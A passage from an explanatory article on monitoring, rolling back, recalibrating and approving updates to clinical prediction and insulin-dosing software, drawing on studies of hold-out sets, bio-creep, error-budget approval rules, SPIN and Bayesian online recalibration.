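A hold-out set separates the policy's effect from other changes more directly. The hospital randomly selects some patients whose clinicians don't see the software's output. If the rate of low glucose rises from 3% to 5% under the policy but stays at 3% in the hold-out set, the policy is the likely cause. If it rises equally in both, the more likely cause is sicker patients or a change in care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that such sets are generally necessary for monitoring and updating prediction models, though they are not yet standard.

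*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more limited experiment, which periodically sets aside a batch of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* also describes a method for detecting whether a model or something external caused a change in a data stream.

These experiments are slow and ethically difficult. With 10% of patients held out, an ordinary comparison would need about 6,700 patient-days to distinguish 5% from 3% with 80% power, even if every patient-day were independent. On the 50-patient ward, that would take about four and a half months. During that time, one patient in ten would go without the policy's advice, which is hard to justify if a trial has already shown that the policy helps.

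## Responding to an alarm and updating the policy

When a monitor raises an alarm, staff know that something may have changed, but not what it is, and patients are still receiving the policy's doses. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of software for examining tissue samples, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, so that staff know when to investigate and when to suspend the software. With the e-process described in the last section, a hospital could start to investigate when the evidence reaches 5, where the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%, and restrict the policy when it reaches 20.

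Staff should check the data first, because a data fault can look like harm to patients. If a laboratory switches units, software set up for mg/dL will misread a safe glucose level of 8 mmol/L (144 mg/dL) as 8 mg/dL, which is extremely low. A data fault can still endanger patients, because the policy may be choosing doses from the same wrong readings.

If the possible harm is severe, the hospital should limit it before anyone knows the cause. Lowering the maximum insulin dose from 10 units to 6 takes effect at once and is easy to verify, but it may leave some patients' glucose too high and does not prevent a harmful 4-unit dose. The hospital can also switch an automatic system to giving advice, so that clinicians can refuse bad doses, though they will not catch every one. Another option is to return to an earlier version of the policy (a rollback) or to standard care. With vasopressors, a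 clinician must take over the infusion at once.

### Checking the fallback

An earlier version of a policy may have a good record only because its patients were different. For example, two versions of the insulin policy that performed equally well when group B made up 10% of patient-days may perform differently when that share rises to 30%.

| Version | Low-glucose days in group A | Low-glucose days in group B | Overall, 10% group B | Overall, 30% group B |
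|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2% | 12% | 3% | 5% |
| Earlier | 1.5% | 16.5% | 3% | 6% |

The current version has broken the 4% limit, but a rollback would make matters worse. Standard care's current performance also needs checking. If the hospital keeps a hold-out set of patients who receive standard care, their recent results show how well it works now. Without one, staff may have only old figures, and clinicians who have relied on the software for a year may be out of practice at making decisions without it.

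### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

*High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after staff have found the root cause, not as an automatic response. The right remedy depends on the kind of shift.

| Likely cause | Typical sign | Response to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Records disagree with bedside measurements | Repair the data feed and keep the faulty records out of training |
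| Case-mix shift | Group shares change, but each group's rate of harm does not | Restrict the policy in the high-risk group, then retrain it for that group |
| Response shift | Harm rises among patients with the same recorded state | Recalibrate if everyone changed alike; otherwise retrain, perhaps with a new input such as steroid use |
| Practice shift | The change follows a new guideline, drug or recording method | Correct the inputs, or retrain on records from the new practice |
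| Policy-induced shift | Harm rises under the policy but not in the hold-out set | Return to standard care, since the policy's own records could repeat the error |

Recalibration keeps a model and adjusts its output. According to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), it often works as well as a more extensive revision when a model still ranks patients correctly but overstates or understates risk throughout. Suppose a shield forecasts low glucose in 5% of patients and 10% have it. Adding 0.75 to the log-odds of every forecast raises a 5% forecast to 10% and a 24% forecast to 40%. Developers estimate only one number, so they need relatively little data.

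Doses are harder to recalibrate than forecasts. Raising every insulin dose by 20% would help if all patients had become equally less sensitive to insulin, but it would overdose anyone whose sensitivity had not changed.

Retraining can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) tested full refitting with 250 new responses, which typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. Refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score alone. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes an automatic check for whether enough data have arrived since a shift. Across four non-clinical datasets, retraining based on this check matched or beat retraining with the best fixed amount of data. For a dosing policy, the doses in the new records would also need to overlap enough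 with those the retrained version would recommend.

Withdrawing a policy makes sense when harm is severe, when the cause remains unknown, or when standard care works as well as the policy. Patients lose the policy's benefit when it is withdrawn, so a hospital needs a stronger reason to withdraw one that a trial has shown to work.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) automated a similar sequence and tested it on 13 data streams, though not in clinical use. Their system retrains only if it has detected drift, has enough recent outcomes and has measured a fall in accuracy. It releases each new model in stages and restores the old one if the new one does worse. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the system blocks retraining until the data recover or a long waiting period ends.

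Removing the staged release and rollback improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction. But the score counted every wrong prediction equally, whereas a single insulin overdose can do more harm than many correct doses do good. The case for rollback in medicine therefore depends mainly on how severe rare errors are, which this experiment did not measure.

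### How small updates add up

Suppose the original insulin policy causes low glucose on 2% of patient-days, and an update passes if its rate is at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the version it replaces. If every update uses the whole margin, the rate reaches 4% after four updates. The fifth takes it to 4.5%, above the hospital's limit, although every update passed its test.

Software can get worse over a series of updates if each version only has to be not much worse than the last. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials that hold new drugs to the same standard. A maker might cause it without bad intentions, by dropping an expensive measurement to make the software cheaper or by repeatedly fitting the software too closely to its training data.

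Comparing every update with the original version would keep the rate from rising above 2.5%. But if one update lowered the rate to 1%, a later one could raise it to 2.5% and still pass. A stricter rule compares each update with every version approved so far, so that patients keep most of the improvement.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) combined that stricter comparison with a limited error budget. Each test of a new candidate uses part of the budget, because it might approve a bad version by chance. In the paper's simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds. If the limit is spread evenly, each candidate can have roughly a 1.3% chance of being wrongly approved. The budget recovers as old tests leave the window and, in one variant, also when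 a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

In a simulation of diagnostic software, each update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity and be at most 5 points worse on the other. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The table shows sensitivity.

| Approval rule | Final, when proposals gradually worsened | Final, when proposals rose and fell | Average, when developers retrained on growing data |
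|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Compare with the last version | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Compare with the original | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Compare with all versions, within an error budget | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Approve everything | Falls to chance | 71% | 92% |

The error budget prevented the slow decline and kept the gains when quality rose and fell, but it also delayed good updates. When developers retrained on growing data, the updates were usually improvements, so approving all of them gave much higher average sensitivity.

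These results assume the patients stay the same. In another simulation, the best version changed over time, and the budgeted rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. The study also covers software that makes predictions, not software that chooses treatments. If a response shift has raised the original policy's rate of low glucose to 6%, a candidate at 6.3% could pass every comparison with earlier versions. An update therefore also needs to meet the safety limit on current patients.

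Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, handles changing patient populations by letting the software decline to make a prediction, at a fixed penalty. The method runs several approval rules together and gives more weight to those with lower recent error. If conditions change only a limited amount between rounds, it keeps the average error below the penalty for declining plus a chosen margin.

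Feng tested the learned rule on intensive-care records by predicting deaths over ten years, with a retrained model proposed every quarter. The locked model's error rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Error averaged 0.075 when every update was approved and about 0.08 under the learned rule. The rule's protection made predictions slightly less accurate than approving every update here because the retrained models happened to be good.

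For a dosing policy, declining would mean handing the decision back to a clinician. The guarantee would then depend on knowing how much harm standard care causes, which can also change as the patient population changes.

### Forecasting whether an update will be safe

A policy's past average can be a poor guide to its future performance when conditions are changing. Suppose an existing policy keeps glucose in range 70% of the time in every quarter, while a candidate's estimated figures for four successive quarters are 78%, 75%, 72% and 69%. The candidate has the higher average, 73.5%, but if its trend continues, it will fall to 66% next quarter.

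Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore test the forecast instead of the average. Their method, SPIN, extends the Seldonian tests described earlier. After finding a candidate on one part of the data, it uses the rest as follows:

1. It uses importance sampling to estimate how well the candidate and the existing policy would have done in each past episode.
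2. It fits a curve to each policy's estimates over time and extends both curves into the future.
3. It repeatedly changes the signs of the curve-fitting errors at random and refits the curves to measure the uncertainty of the forecasts.
4. It releases the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound for the existing policy.

The existing policy gets a forecast too, because it may also be getting worse. Each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, so the chance of releasing a worse policy should be at most about 5%.

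Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption moved back and forth between two settings. The policy calculated each mealtime dose as

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR},$$

where $CF$ is the expected fall in glucose per unit of insulin and $CR$ is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. They started with values close to the best for the patient's initial condition, as a doctor might, and let the software propose changes.

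SPIN released worse policies at a rate near the 5% target. A similar method that assumed no change over time improved treatment about as much on average but released worse policies far more often. It failed most often when the patient changed slowly, because its estimates then had little uncertainty but reflected an outdated average. When the patient changed quickly, the estimates were so uncertain that the method seldom updated the policy. A simulated recommendation system showed the same pattern. The method that assumed no change failed 20% of the time at the slowest speed and 12% at the fastest, compared with 5% and 7% for SPIN.

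The diabetes result is encouraging because the patient's real trend did not exactly fit SPIN's curve. But SPIN assumes smooth change, so it gives no assurance after a sudden change, such as a new steroid protocol. It also assumes that the policy's own actions do not cause the change, and it requires the probabilities of past actions. SPIN counts an update as safe if it does at least as well as the existing policy, so an update can pass even when both policies cause more lows than the hospital allows.

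### Recalibrating after every patient

Forecasts can change more often than doses if developers limit how much the changes can hurt. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, combine a locked model's score $f_1$ with the score $f_t$ of a model that developers keep refitting:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\theta_0-\theta_1 f_1-\theta_2 f_t\big)}.$$

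The weight on the refitted model, $\theta_2$, starts at zero. After each outcome or small batch of outcomes, Bayes' rule updates the weights, so the refitted model gains influence only as it proves useful. If the refitted model deteriorates, weight can shift back to the locked model.

They prove a bound on the average extra prediction loss compared with keeping the original model locked. With $d$ weights and $T$ patients, it shrinks roughly as

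$$\frac{d}{T}\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d}\Big).$$

Ignoring constants, the bound on extra loss with three weights is about 0.031 after 500 patients and 0.0045 after 5,000. This bound holds however the patients change. A second version is designed for cases where the best weights change over time. It can adapt faster, but part of its bound does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

Feng and colleagues replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020 to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Recalibration alone cut the calibration error from 1.53 to 0.69, and the faster-adapting version cut it to 0.45. Adding the refitted model raised the AUROC from 0.904 to about 0.925. Refitting without the Bayesian weights ranked patients just as well but had a higher calibration error and no guarantee.

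The guarantee covers only average performance over the whole period. Predictions can be worse than the locked model's for a while, especially early on or after a bad refit, and those for a small group can be worse throughout. Protecting every group requires recalibrating for each group separately. The method also assumes that staff can observe outcomes unaffected by the software's advice, so it suits a shield's forecasts better than dose selection. Even for forecasts, unrecorded snacks could distort the update, as described earlier.

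### Frequent updates or occasional review

Those who favour updating expect locked software to go out of date. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies tell users to expect the performance of such software to decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but warns that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will deteriorate.

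*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* provides direct clinical evidence for updating. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly on the main calibration measure, so most of the benefit did not depend on weekly updates.

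Others prefer fewer updates with a full evaluation of each. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) warns that continuous updates may cause drift. The suicide-screening study shows that a hasty refit can do harm, and training on the most recent earlier survey did not reliably help there. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a test of updating only when monitoring showed a need. Over six years, this approach led to one retraining and two recalibrations of a kidney-injury model, which was better calibrated than under the alternatives, including yearly retraining.

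All this evidence comes from prediction models. Past records are a weaker test of new doses than of new forecasts, so each substantial update to a dosing policy needs more evidence. That favours keeping the dosing policy fixed between reviews and updating it when monitoring shows a need, while recalibrating forecasts more often. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a similar division for diagnostic software, in which experts carry out a full review every couple of years and automatic rules approve changes in between. For insulin or vasopressors, two years would be too long to wait after an alarm, and the automatic rules would need an absolute limit on harm as well as a comparison with earlier versions.
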